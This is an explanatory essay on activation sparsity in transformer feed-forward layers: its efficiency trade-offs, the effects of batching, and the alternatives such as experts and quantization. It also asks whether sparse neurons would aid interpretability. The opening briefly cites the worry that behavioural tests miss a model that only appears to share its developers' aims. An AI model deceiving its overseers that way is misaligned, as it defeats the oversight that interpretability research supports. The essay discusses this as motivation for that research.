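# Will frontier AI developers adopt activation sparsity, and what would interpretability gain?

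## Sparse activations, gated layers and the hope placed in them

A neural network has activation sparsity when only a small share of its internal units, or neurons, are active for any one input. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a model with 90% activation sparsity, a tenth of the neurons are active for each token, and a different tenth are active for the next.

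Activation sparsity interests engineers who run large models because they could skip the arithmetic for inactive neurons. It also interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a model does from its internal workings, because a short list of active neurons might leave them less to understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey that field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and argue that it matters for safety because tests of outward behaviour are weak against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They also doubt that present interpretability methods are good enough to make up for that weakness. If the cheapest way to run a leading model also made its neurons readable, safety researchers would get, without extra work, the readability they now try to achieve with add-on tools.

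### Inside a feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward layers account for over two thirds of the parameters and, in larger models, over 80% of the arithmetic, according to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026).

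The original layer computes y = W2 A(W1x). The matrix W1 turns the token's vector x into a longer vector, the activation function A acts on each entry of that vector, and W2 brings the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector, measured after A. It corresponds to one row of W1, which determines the inputs it responds to, and one column of W2, which it adds to the output.

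Suppose a layer has four neurons and receives the input x = (2, 1). If the rows of W1 are (1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, −3) and (−1, 0), then W1x is (2, −1, −3, −2). The classic activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to exactly zero, which gives (2, 0, 0, 0). One neuron in four is active, so the sparsity is 75%. If the active neuron's column of W2 is (0.5, 1), the output is 2 × (0.5, 1) = (1, 2). The other three columns don't affect the output, so a computer need not fetch them from memory. Squared ReLU, which also squares the positive values, gives (4, 0, 0, 0), with the zeros in the same places.

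Current models mostly use a gated layer, y = W2(A(W1x) * W3x), where the asterisk means multiplication neuron by neuron. A third matrix, W3, produces a second set of numbers, and the activated first set scales them up or down. The function A is now a smooth one, usually SiLU, which multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e^−z). Engineers call the whole design SwiGLU, or GeGLU when A is the similar function GELU. Suppose W3x comes to 1, 2, 3 and −1:

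| Neuron | W1x | ReLU(W1x) | SiLU(W1x) | W3x | Gated with SiLU | Gated with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −0.14 | 3 | −0.43 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | −0.24 | −1 | 0.24 | 0 |

With SiLU, every neuron has a nonzero value, so the sparsity is zero. The smooth function causes this rather than the gate, since a ReLU inside the gate keeps all three zeros (last column).

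An engineer can still treat small values in the SiLU layer as zero, but this changes the layer's output. If the remaining columns of W2 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the full SiLU layer outputs (0.58, 1.57), while keeping only neuron 1 gives (0.88, 1.76). So "75% sparsity" is exact for the ReLU layer but only approximate for the SiLU layer. A top-k activation instead keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero, both during and after training.

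### How the zeros appeared and then went away

Early transformers were not designed to be sparse, but Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that T5, a Google language model that uses ReLU, became sparse during training. At the start, about half the neurons were active for a given token, as expected from random weights. By the end, the average across layers was 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. A layer of T5-Base has 3,072 neurons, so on average about 83 per layer were active for a given token.

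In the first layer of a trained T5, about 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than one token in ten, but every neuron fired on at least one, so dead neurons do not explain the sparsity. Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons, though wider layers had more active neurons in total.

A low share of active neurons is not enough to show that the neurons mean anything, because networks fitted to noise, which have no concepts to distribute among their neurons, also become sparse. Li and colleagues trained image models on randomly shuffled labels, and separately on images of pure noise, and in both cases fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer stayed active. When they supplied endless fresh noise, so that the model could not memorise it, the share in the middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below the half that were active at the start of training. They tentatively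 attribute the sparsity to the training process. For a simplified network at the start of training, they prove that the error falls on average when any positive activation shrinks, so gradient descent pushes activations down whatever the data are.

By then developers were already leaving ReLU. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared activation functions in otherwise matched models, cutting the gated layers from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to offset the parameters added by their third matrix. Plain ReLU had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 1.677, compared with 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU. A gated layer with ReLU inside scored 1.645, so adding the gate accounted for roughly three quarters of the improvement and switching to a smooth function accounted for the rest. Shazeer offered no explanation for the results, crediting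 "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood.

The industry adopted the smooth version anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use SwiGLU. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much smoother functions improve quality. Cetin and colleagues call the benefits minor but consistent. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, call them marginal at best, having found little difference between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with several functions. Training from scratch with ReLU can also leave some neurons permanently dead, as Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) note in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*. The choice was probably easy at the time, because the zeros that developers gave up were of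 little use to them: Li and colleagues themselves stressed that existing chips could not exploit scattered zeros well.

Switching from ReLU to smooth activation functions removed almost all of the sparsity. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 97% sparsity in OPT 6.7B, an open model with ReLU, against 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses a SiLU gate. Their paper began the effort to restore sparsity. They replaced the smooth function with ReLU in the finished models and trained them on 30 billion more tokens, which brought Falcon to 94% but Llama, with its gated layers, only to 62%.

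Others have since forced sparsity with top-k rules, or added a small predictor of which neurons will matter. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists these methods' problems as lower quality, extra parameters and, for top-k, a sorting step that could slow training as much as tenfold. Other researchers keep the smooth activation function and look for values small enough to ignore. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the resulting methods as fragmented and model-specific, because techniques built for exact zeros do not carry over to smooth functions.

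### Other ways to make a model cheaper

Activation sparsity has to compete with methods that developers already use, such as mixture-of-experts. A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward layer into many blocks, called experts. A small router network picks a few experts for each token, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses at any one step. The neurons inside a chosen expert may all be active. If many of them are zero, the model also has intra-expert sparsity. Schug (2026) points out in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* that the experts in large current models are still big and dense, so billions of parameters are active per token.

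Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35 but introduces rounding errors.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The developer then serves the small model, which is cheaper to run because it has fewer parameters, whether or not any of its neurons are inactive.

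How much each method saves depends on how the model is run. During decoding, the model generates tokens one after another, and at each step the hardware processes a batch of tokens, usually from many users. Two tokens in a batch seldom activate the same neurons, so a neuron that is idle for one token may be needed for another, which makes it harder to skip.

Weight sparsity means that most of a model's connections are zero for every input, whereas with activation sparsity, which activations are zero depends on the input. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among the methods for making models interpretable by design, along with training that makes a model's features sparse.

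### Why few active neurons might be readable ones

Writing down what each neuron detects is the obvious way to read a neural network, but it mostly fails in language models because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. A neuron that responds to one thing is called monosemantic.

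Polysemanticity has been observed, but superposition, the leading explanation for it, is a hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model represents more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, with different features sharing some of the same neurons. This overlap causes interference, since one feature's activity looks like faint activity in others. But if each feature is rare, two of them seldom occur together, so the interference seldom does harm.

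Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this with small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained one to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a second experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron served one feature when the features were common, but as the features grew rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, serving several features each, until all of them were.

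Two uses of "sparse" are easy to confuse here. Sparse *features*, which seldom occur in the data, encourage superposition, while sparse *activations*, meaning that few neurons fire at once, might discourage it.

Interpretability researchers want a sparse basis, which is a set of units where only a few are active at once and each has a meaning people can state. Ordinary neurons seldom meet these conditions, so researchers build a sparse basis after the model is trained. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a trained model's activations with a much larger set of units, only a few of them active, and then reconstructs the original activations from those few. A transcoder also uses a few active units from a large set, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input.

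Both require extra training, and neither reconstructs the original perfectly. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) raises the deeper worry that nobody can tell whether the units these methods find are the ones the model computes with or artefacts of the method. If the model's own neurons formed a sparse basis, that worry would largely disappear.

Ordinary neurons may be more useful for interpretability than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computation as sparse autoencoder units, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. This reduces what interpretability would gain from a new architecture, though neurons in a small set that controls a behaviour can still have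 several functions.

Korznikov and colleagues' intuition for why sparse activations would help is that when a layer is very wide and only a handful of its neurons may fire at once, each neuron must specialise. If a neuron fires for both Korean text and legal citations, the next layer has to distinguish the two using the other active neurons, and when few are active, they provide little information.

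"Must" is too strong, however. Sparsity encourages neurons to specialise, but there are more than 10^160 ways to choose 83 active neurons out of 3,072, which leaves ample room for codes in which a feature is a combination of neurons.

"Toy Models of Superposition" makes a better argument, based on the arithmetic each neuron requires. Suppose one neuron fires for feature A on one token in a thousand and for feature B on a different one in a thousand. In an ordinary layer, every neuron requires the same arithmetic whether or not it fires, so splitting this one into two dedicated neurons doubles the arithmetic. If only firing required arithmetic, the split would add none, because the two dedicated neurons together would fire exactly as often as the shared one did, and it would remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues conclude that superposition would probably not be the best strategy in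 that case, and they report preliminary calculations that also suggest this.

They also say that world is probably too optimistic. One reason is that idle neurons still occupy memory. Another is that the argument works only if the layer grows. If a developer makes the existing neurons fire less often without adding more, the model gains no spare neurons to split features into.

### The argument and what would count as adoption

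The hope is that efficiency pressure will lead developers to make frontier models activation-sparse, and that this kind of sparsity will give interpretability researchers a readable basis. Versions of the second claim have appeared in efficiency research from early on. Li and colleagues, for example, suggested that their finding might lead to more interpretable networks. Schug presents extreme sparsity as a possible path to feed-forward layers that are both efficient and interpretable, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to make transformers very sparse without losing performance.

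In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues had already proposed that researchers look for architectures that are easier to interpret and perform about as well as the standard one, and then advocate for them. This plan does not depend on developers having commercial reasons to adopt sparsity.

The links can fail separately. Developers might get their savings elsewhere, or they might adopt sparsity and leave the neurons as muddled as before. It also matters what "adopt" means, because three different things go by that name:

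1. Exact zeros occur in the model. This is a fact about the activation function and the training, and OPT 6.7B meets it at 97%.
2. The software that serves the model skips the zeros and so saves money. This does not follow from the zeros being there. Cetin and colleagues observe that sparse operations often run slower than dense ones on modern graphics processors, and that earlier attempts to profit from activation sparsity have yet to see practical adoption.
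3. The sparsity is strong enough, in enough of the layers, for the neurons to serve as a sparse basis.

Developers seeking efficiency want zero activations only because the computation on them can be skipped. Efficiency alone gives them no particular reason to push a model as far as a sparse basis. They can stop at whatever level of sparsity makes the model efficient enough, or sparsify only some layers, as Google did with its small open model Gemma 3n. The remaining gap can be large. In a layer of 8,192 neurons, 90% sparsity leaves about 819 active for each token, while the small top-k model that Korznikov and colleagues built to be readable allows eight.

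## What skipping inactive neurons saves, compared with the alternatives

If 90% of a gated layer's neurons are zero for some token, skipping them can make the layer at most 2.5 times faster, by a count of operations. The speedup falls short of tenfold because the computer has to find the zeros before it can skip anything.

### The gate limits the saving

If a token's vector has length D and a gated layer has H neurons, each of the layer's three matrices costs H × D multiplications, so the layer costs 3HD. The zeros appear in A(W1x), which means the computer has to multiply by all of W1 first. Once it knows which neurons are zero, it can leave out their rows of W3 and their columns of W2. If a share s of the neurons is zero, the cost is

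HD + 2(1 − s)HD = (3 − 2s)HD

and the number of operations falls by a factor of 3/(3 − 2s), the formula that Lomeli and colleagues use. That comes to 1.5 at 50% sparsity, 2.5 at 90% and 2.94 at 99%, and it never exceeds 3. Going from 90% to 99% silences nine tenths of the neurons that were still active, yet the layer gains less than a fifth in speed. On this count alone, developers have little reason to go much beyond 90%.

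The older layer without a gate saves less. It has two matrices, and the computer can skip part of only one, so the factor is 2/(2 − s), which is 1.8 at 90% sparsity and at most 2.

A gate that needs fewer operations increases the maximum possible saving. Lomeli and colleagues replace the gate matrix W1 with two thin matrices, which reduce the token's vector to an eighth of its length and then expand it to one number per neuron. They add a fixed matrix with a single 1 in each row, which takes almost no computation to apply. They use the parameters this saves to enlarge W2 and W3, so the layer is wider but its total size is unchanged. Their standard layer needs 8D² operations. In the new layer, the gate needs 0.59D² and the other two matrices need 7.41D². At 90% sparsity, those two matrices need only 0.74D², which brings the total to 1.33D², 6 times fewer operations than the standard layer.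 The gate's 0.59D² remains however few neurons are active, so the reduction can't exceed about 13.5 times.

You et al. also reduce the gate's computation, by feeding it only half of the token's vector and giving the other half to the second matrix. This can cut the layer's computation by a factor of at most 4, or 3.2 with 8% of neurons active. Both designs change the architecture, so they suit a developer about to train a new model better than one who wants to speed up an existing one.

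Developers can also leave the layer unchanged and train a small separate network to predict which neurons will matter, but running this predictor takes time too. *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that on OPT-66B, a large open model with ReLU, such a predictor and the sparse layer together could take longer than the ordinary layer when many neurons were active.

### The rest of the model dilutes it

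Suppose feed-forward layers take 60% of decoding time. Making them 2.5 times faster cuts the total to 64% of the original (24% for the feed-forward layers and 40% for everything else), so the whole model runs about 1.56 times faster. Lomeli and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.53 times on a CPU. With the gate that needs less compute, the total falls to 50% and the speedup is 2 times. Even if the feed-forward layers took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5 times.

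These calculations count operations, but when a model decodes for a single user, reading the weights from memory takes far longer than multiplying by them. Skipping inactive neurons reduces reads and multiplications by the same factor, because each weight is read once and multiplied once per token.

The 60% varies with the length of the text. Attention layers reread a record of all earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, at every step, so the cache's share of memory reads grows with the text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate these reads for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding*. Feed-forward weights account for 71.5% of the reads after 512 tokens and 54.4% after about 33,000. With 90% sparsity, the model could run 1.75 times as fast at the shorter length and 1.48 times as fast at the longer one.

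### What a batch does to the saving

Because reading a weight is the slow part of decoding, large services read it once and use it for a whole batch of tokens. Sparsity then saves a read only if no token in the batch needs the neuron. If each token independently activates a share p of the neurons, a batch of B tokens needs a share 1 − (1 − p)^B of them:

| Tokens in the batch | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity | 8 active neurons of 8,192 |
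|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 32 | 97% | 28% | 3% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 22% |

The computer also reads all of W1 every time, so at 90% sparsity it reads 71% of the layer for a batch of 8 and 98% for a batch of 32.

The feed-forward layer also accounts for a smaller share of memory reads as more users are served, because they share the weights but each has a separate cache. By Lee and colleagues' figures, feed-forward weights make up 69% of the reads when Qwen3-8B serves one user with about 4,000 tokens of text. The same calculation gives about 32% for 32 such users. So 90% sparsity would remove about 41% of all memory traffic for the single user, and less than 1% for the 32.

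Extreme sparsity still saves memory reads at batch sizes where moderate sparsity no longer does, as the right-hand columns of the table show, and this complicates the earlier point about stopping at 90%. The last column uses the limit of eight active neurons per token from Korznikov and colleagues' readable model. Even a batch of 256 tokens would need only 22% of such a layer. A developer who serves large batches and wants to save memory reads therefore has a reason to go past 99%, if the model's quality holds up there. With a standard gate, this can still reduce the layer's memory reads by at most a factor of 3.

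In practice, the sets of neurons that different tokens use aren't independent, and any overlap reduces the share a batch needs. If every token used the same 10% of neurons, the batch would need only that 10%. At 50% sparsity, the overlap seems to be slight. Lee and colleagues kept about half of the entries in the vectors that enter each matrix of Llama-3.1-8B. They found that four sequences together needed 92% of the weights and eight needed 98.5%, compared with the 94% and 99.6% expected if the choices were independent. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times over, reports that 16 sequences, each keeping half the neurons, together needed at least 99.8% of them. But at 50% sparsity a batch needs nearly all the weights unless the overlap is very strong, so neither result is much evidence about models with 90% sparsity.

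Shrestha and colleagues tested sparser models. In OPT-66B, the early layers stay sparse even in large batches, mainly because each token activates under 1% of their neurons, while the deeper layers become less sparse as the batch grows. In a version of Llama-2-7B whose smooth activation function others had replaced with ReLU, sparsity fell quickly as batch size grew, with no clear pattern across layers. They suspect that this model had too little extra training to develop stable patterns.

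Overlap is strongest within one text, where Cetin and colleagues note that active neurons are highly correlated. This helps when a model reads a long prompt, but a decoding batch usually contains one token from each of many unrelated conversations. A service could try to group similar conversations. Shrestha and colleagues say that a method called Herd does this for batches of up to four, but they think matching arbitrary requests on the fly would be very hard.

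They propose skipping attention heads instead. Each attention layer has several heads, which read the cache separately, so skipping a head for one user saves reads regardless of what the other users need. Lee and colleagues' calculations also support reducing cache reads when requests are batched. For Llama-3.1-8B, halving the weight reads saves more than dropping 70% of the cache reads until the text reaches about 76,000 tokens. With four sequences in the batch, that threshold falls to about 3,000 tokens. Attention is therefore a better target than the feed-forward layer for engineers who want sparsity in a busy service, but sparse attention would not make neurons easier to interpret.

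### Why the saving in arithmetic is hard to collect

Batching doesn't change the computation each token requires. With 32 tokens at 90% sparsity, nine in ten of the multiplications by W3 and W2 still involve a zero, and skipping them would still cut the total number of operations by a factor of 2.5. Two obstacles make it hard to turn that reduction into an equal speedup.

Arithmetic may not be the main limit on decoding speed. Lee and colleagues put decoding for a single sequence at about one operation per byte read, two orders of magnitude below the point at which arithmetic limits an A100, a common data-centre GPU. Roughly a hundred tokens have to share each weight read to reach that point. When between a few dozen and about a hundred tokens share each read, 90% sparsity saves almost no reads, and the arithmetic it saves hardly shortens the decoding step.

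The other obstacle appears in larger batches and when the model processes a prompt. GPUs reach their highest speeds by multiplying dense blocks of numbers, so zeros save nothing unless they fill a whole block. A block of 8 tokens by 8 neurons, which is small for this hardware, has 64 entries. At 90% sparsity, with zeros scattered at random, the chance that all of them are zero is 0.9^64, or about one in 850. At 99% sparsity, the chance rises to 53%, which is another reason why extreme sparsity might save computing time where moderate sparsity doesn't.

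The alternative is to collect each token's active neurons into a dense block. That takes extra work to record where they are, and it gives up much of the benefit of using each weight for many tokens. Park, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, built this into vLLM, widely used software for serving models. They call its lower top speed a fundamental limitation, and their system measures the batch size at which dense computation becomes faster and switches back to it. Cetin and colleagues wrote faster code for modern NVIDIA chips and trained models to more than 99% sparsity, but their batched forward passes ran only about 17% to 20% faster. If feed-forward layers were 60% of the computation, we would expect a speedup of about 66% from the reduction in operations.

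Better software could close part of this gap. Park and colleagues suggest switching neurons on and off in groups of 4 to 32, which would suit the hardware better but lose a little precision. Because each group would switch as a unit, the layer would start to resemble a mixture-of-experts.

### Mixture-of-experts

Lomeli and colleagues cite the observation that a gate is like a router that chooses among single neurons. By this analogy, activation sparsity is a mixture-of-experts with one neuron per expert and a router that takes up a third of the layer. Larger experts improve on this by grouping neurons together and using a router that takes up less of the layer.

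Park and colleagues list an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that has 256 experts of 512 neurons in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token. Its router computes 256 numbers per token. The 8 chosen experts have 4,096 neurons, each of which requires a row or column from three matrices, so the router adds only about 2% to their arithmetic. Because the router runs before all three matrices, the saving isn't limited to a factor of 3. Leaving aside the shared expert that every token uses, the layer does about a thirty-first of the arithmetic that running all its experts would take. The saving at equal quality is smaller, because a developer who didn't use experts would train a dense model much smaller than all the experts combined.

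Batching reduces the savings in memory reads for experts just as it does for neurons. If tokens choose their 8 of 256 experts independently of one another, a batch of 32 tokens uses 1 − (1 − 8/256)^32, or about 64%, of the experts, and a batch of 256 uses practically all of them. Experts have the advantage over neurons in arithmetic. Each expert is one contiguous block of weights, so the software can gather all the tokens that chose it and multiply them by those weights in one operation. In a batch of 1,024 tokens, each expert receives 32 on average, which is enough for an ordinary dense multiplication. The hardware therefore does only the arithmetic for the chosen experts, in the form it handles best.

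Activation sparsity can also be used inside the experts. Such a model already skips 97% of its feed-forward weights for each token, and 90% sparsity inside the chosen experts would lower the share it reads from 3.1% to 1.25%. That is again a factor of 2.5, but it applies to far fewer weights. Park and colleagues found that the expert layers took about 45% of the running time, so making them 1.5 to 1.8 times faster made the whole model about 1.2 times faster.

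Lomeli and colleagues point out that experts do help activation sparsity in one way, by shrinking the batch that each expert processes. In a batch of 32 tokens, an expert that receives any tokens receives between one and two on average. At 90% sparsity, those tokens activate only about 15% of the expert's neurons, whereas all 32 would activate 97% of the neurons in a dense model. This benefit mostly disappears at 1,024 tokens, when the batch activates 96% of the neurons.

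Routing tokens to experts can also save only so much computation, because routers are hard to train and some send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. In the largest Qwen models that Park and colleagues tested, under 2% of the neurons in the chosen experts were enough to keep 95% of the benchmark score, as long as the shared expert kept all its neurons. They estimate that a developer would need about 50 times as many experts to reach that level of sparsity by routing alone. If routing stops improving, sparsity inside experts is the natural next step.

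### Quantization and distillation

Quantizing weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts weight traffic to a quarter for every token at every batch size. In the example above, quantizing only the feed-forward layers shrinks their 60 units to 15 and the total to 55, which makes the model 1.82 times faster, compared with 1.56 times from sparsity. Quantization also works on attention weights. In Qwen3-8B, feed-forward and attention weights make up 91% of the reads for a short text, so storing both in 4 bits could make decoding for one user about 3.2 times faster. Quantization doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, so where those are the bottleneck, the chip must also compute in fewer bits to run faster.

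Sparsity saves little after quantization. Its 2.5-fold reduction now takes 15 units down to 6, instead of 60 down to 24, so it saves 9 units rather than 36. This speeds up the quantized model by a factor of 1.2.

Activation sparsity and lower-precision weights can be combined. In Lomeli and colleagues' tests on feed-forward layers, going from 32-bit to 4-bit weights gave a speedup of 3.35 times, and 90% sparsity with the gate that needs less compute gave 3.31. Using both gave 8.51, somewhat less than the product of the two speedups, which is about 11. The losses in quality did not compound, since moving to 8 bits raised the prediction error of their sparse models slightly less than that of the dense ones.

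A model distilled to half the parameters needs about half the memory reads and half the arithmetic per token, at any batch size and on any hardware, and its cache also shrinks if it has fewer layers. But it is a different and usually weaker model. Pruning deletes weights from a finished model. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) reports that skipping near-zero activations becomes less effective as batches grow, while the smaller matrices left by pruning still reduce the arithmetic directly.

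Distillation may also leave fewer neurons to skip, because smaller models tend to tolerate less sparsity. Park and colleagues silenced neurons in finished models until the benchmark score fell to 95% of its original value. A model with 1 billion parameters reached that point at 26.5% sparsity and one with 400 billion at 90.8%. By the formula, those levels give factors of 1.2 and 2.5. However, the models differ in more than size, and Lomeli and colleagues have trained models with under a billion parameters to about 90% sparsity.

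### What is left to save

None of these methods rules out activation sparsity; large batches come closer to doing that. The table gives the feed-forward weight data that a model reads in one step, as a share of what it would read at 16 bits with nothing skipped, assuming that tokens choose neurons and experts independently:

| Method | 1 token | 32 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
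| 90% activation sparsity | 40% | 98% | 100% | 2.5 times less, with scattered gaps |
| 8 of 256 experts | 3% | 64% | 100% | 32 times less, in dense blocks |
| 8 of 256 experts, 90% sparse inside | 1% | 28% | 97% | 80 times less, with scattered gaps |
| 4-bit weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | The same, unless the chip computes in 4 bits |
| Distillation to half the size | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 times less |

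On a phone or laptop that runs a dense model for one person, activation sparsity removes 60% of these reads. For a company that already serves a 4-bit mixture-of-experts model, sparsity inside the experts would cut reads from 16% of the original amount to 7% at 32 tokens per step, but only from 25% to 24% at 1,024 tokens. Any further gain at 1,024 tokens would have to come from skipping arithmetic, which current GPUs do badly.

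## Experiments that train models to be sparse

The savings worked out so far assume a model that reaches 90% sparsity and still performs as well as a dense one. Google, Meta, and Sakana AI working with NVIDIA have each tried to train such models and timed the results:

| Study | Largest model | Active neurons per layer | Quality compared with a dense model | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
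| You and colleagues (Google) | 2 billion parameters | 1,106 of 13,824 | Benchmark scores 0.9% lower | Up to 1.79 times on a CPU, 1.40 on a small GPU |
| Cetin and colleagues (Sakana AI, NVIDIA) | 2 billion | 24 of 5,632 | Accuracy of 48.8% instead of 49.1% | 1.21 times on a GPU |
| Lomeli and colleagues (Meta) | 5.8 billion | About 1,600 of 14,200 | Prediction error 0.65% higher | 1.88 times on a CPU; 3.31 on a GPU, feed-forward layers only |

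The speedups were measured on different tasks. Google and Meta timed a model generating one token at a time for one user, while Sakana AI and NVIDIA timed a model processing whole sequences of 2,048 tokens.

### Google: a fixed share of active neurons

Spark Transformer (You et al.) is a version of Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model, with sparse feed-forward and attention layers in place of the originals. It was trained from scratch on the same 2 trillion tokens and with the same procedure as Gemma-2 2B, so the baseline is a model that Google had released.

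To avoid the slow sorting step that top-k rules normally need, You and colleagues estimate the cut-off, a method they call statistical top-k. They treat a layer's activations as draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and set

threshold = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − k/d)

where d is the number of neurons, k is the number to keep, and Q(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard Gaussian lies. To keep 8% of the neurons they need Q(0.92), which is about 1.41. If a token's activations have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 1.81. The layer subtracts this from every value and sets negative results to zero, so 3 becomes 1.19 and 1.5 becomes 0. Without the subtraction, a value that crossed the threshold during training would jump from 0 to 1.81.

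Computing the mean and standard deviation takes about two operations per neuron, so the method barely slows training. The number of active neurons can differ from k, because a trained model's activations may not be Gaussian. In practice they stayed close enough to Gaussian that about 8% of neurons in each layer were active until the end of training.

Statistical top-k works on the output of the reduced gate described earlier. Here, the gate takes as input the first 1,024 of the token vector's 2,304 entries, and the second matrix takes the other 1,280. Because each neuron needs fewer weights, the layer can have 13,824 neurons instead of 9,216 with the same number of parameters. At a context of 8,000 tokens, the number of operations across the whole model falls by a factor of 2.5, but part of that reduction comes from limiting each token to attend to at most 256 others.

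The split input affected the model's quality as well as the compute it needed. When You and colleagues applied statistical top-k to the ordinary Gemma-2 layers, without the split, the prediction error was clearly higher than Gemma-2's, and the gap was still growing when they stopped after 80,000 of 500,000 steps. With the split, most of the gap disappeared. They seem not to have expected this, and they don't explain it. The extra width may have helped, since 8% of a wider layer is more neurons.

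In short runs of 25,000 steps that varied the share of active neurons, error was about the same between 5% and 10% but higher at 3%. This design can therefore go down to around 700 active neurons per layer without much increase in error.

Skipping the inactive entries made decoding 1.35 to 1.79 times faster on a 16-core CPU, depending on prompt length, and 1.25 to 1.40 times faster on an NVIDIA T4, a low-end data-centre GPU. Most of the CPU gain came from the feed-forward layers with short prompts and from attention with long ones, so sparse neurons account for only part of these speedups.

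Those timings are all for a single user, but You and colleagues also measured how fast the CPU processes a prompt in chunks of several tokens. Going from one token to two hardly raised Spark Transformer's throughput, because the two tokens had few active neurons in common. Gemma-2 benefited from larger chunks up to about 8 tokens, where arithmetic became the bottleneck, while Spark Transformer kept improving up to about 64. With 64-token chunks, a 4-core CPU processed a 4,096-token prompt 1.86 times faster with Spark Transformer than with Gemma-2. A CPU can save time by skipping arithmetic even when it processes tokens in a batch, whereas data-centre GPUs do this badly.

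### Sakana AI and NVIDIA: a penalty on activity

Cetin and colleagues addressed the GPU problem directly. Their training recipe, which is simpler than Google's, uses ReLU in the gate and adds an L1 penalty to the training objective. The penalty is a small constant times the average absolute value of the activations. It pushes small activations toward zero as strongly as large ones, which drives many of them to exactly zero. They trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on 10 to 40 billion tokens.

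The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons per layer. With ReLU and no penalty, 911 of them were active for an average token, compared with 29 with the paper's recommended penalty.

The number of active neurons varied widely around that average, which a top-k rule with a fixed k wouldn't allow. The tokens with the most active neurons often had more than ten times the mean. Fragments of web addresses, which are easy to continue, activated very few neurons. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first tokens of a text, where the model has no context to go on. This flexibility may be why the penalty could make activations so much sparser than Google's 5%.

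To take advantage of the zeros, a GPU needs a compact list of the nonzero values and their positions. A GPU multiplies matrices in tiles, and separate groups of threads work on separate tiles. The usual format packs together the nonzero values of an entire row, which spans many tiles, so the threads must either coordinate or make another pass through memory. Cetin and colleagues instead pack the values within each tile, so the same code that computes a tile of the gate can pack it before writing anything to memory. A second piece of code goes through each token's list and fetches only the listed neurons' weights from the other two matrices.

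On H100 GPUs, this code sped up the forward pass by up to 20.5%, with the largest gain in the largest model, and cut energy per token by 12% to 17%. Sparsity can also reduce the memory needed for training, because the GPU has to store a layer's activations until it computes the gradients, and a sparse list takes less space. The three smaller models needed 19% to 28% less memory. The smallest trained 1.5% more slowly than its dense counterpart, and the next two trained 7.1% and 11.6% faster. The largest trained 21.9% faster, but its sparse run used a larger batch on each GPU and more memory than the dense run, so the two aren't directly comparable.

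The baseline in these results is a dense model with ReLU, and developers don't use ReLU. An appendix adds the comparison with SiLU for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Gate | Active neurons | Mean accuracy | Prediction error | Tokens per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 5,632 | 47.1% | 2.240 | 116.5 |
| ReLU | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 | 117.1 |
| ReLU with penalty | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 | 138.0 |

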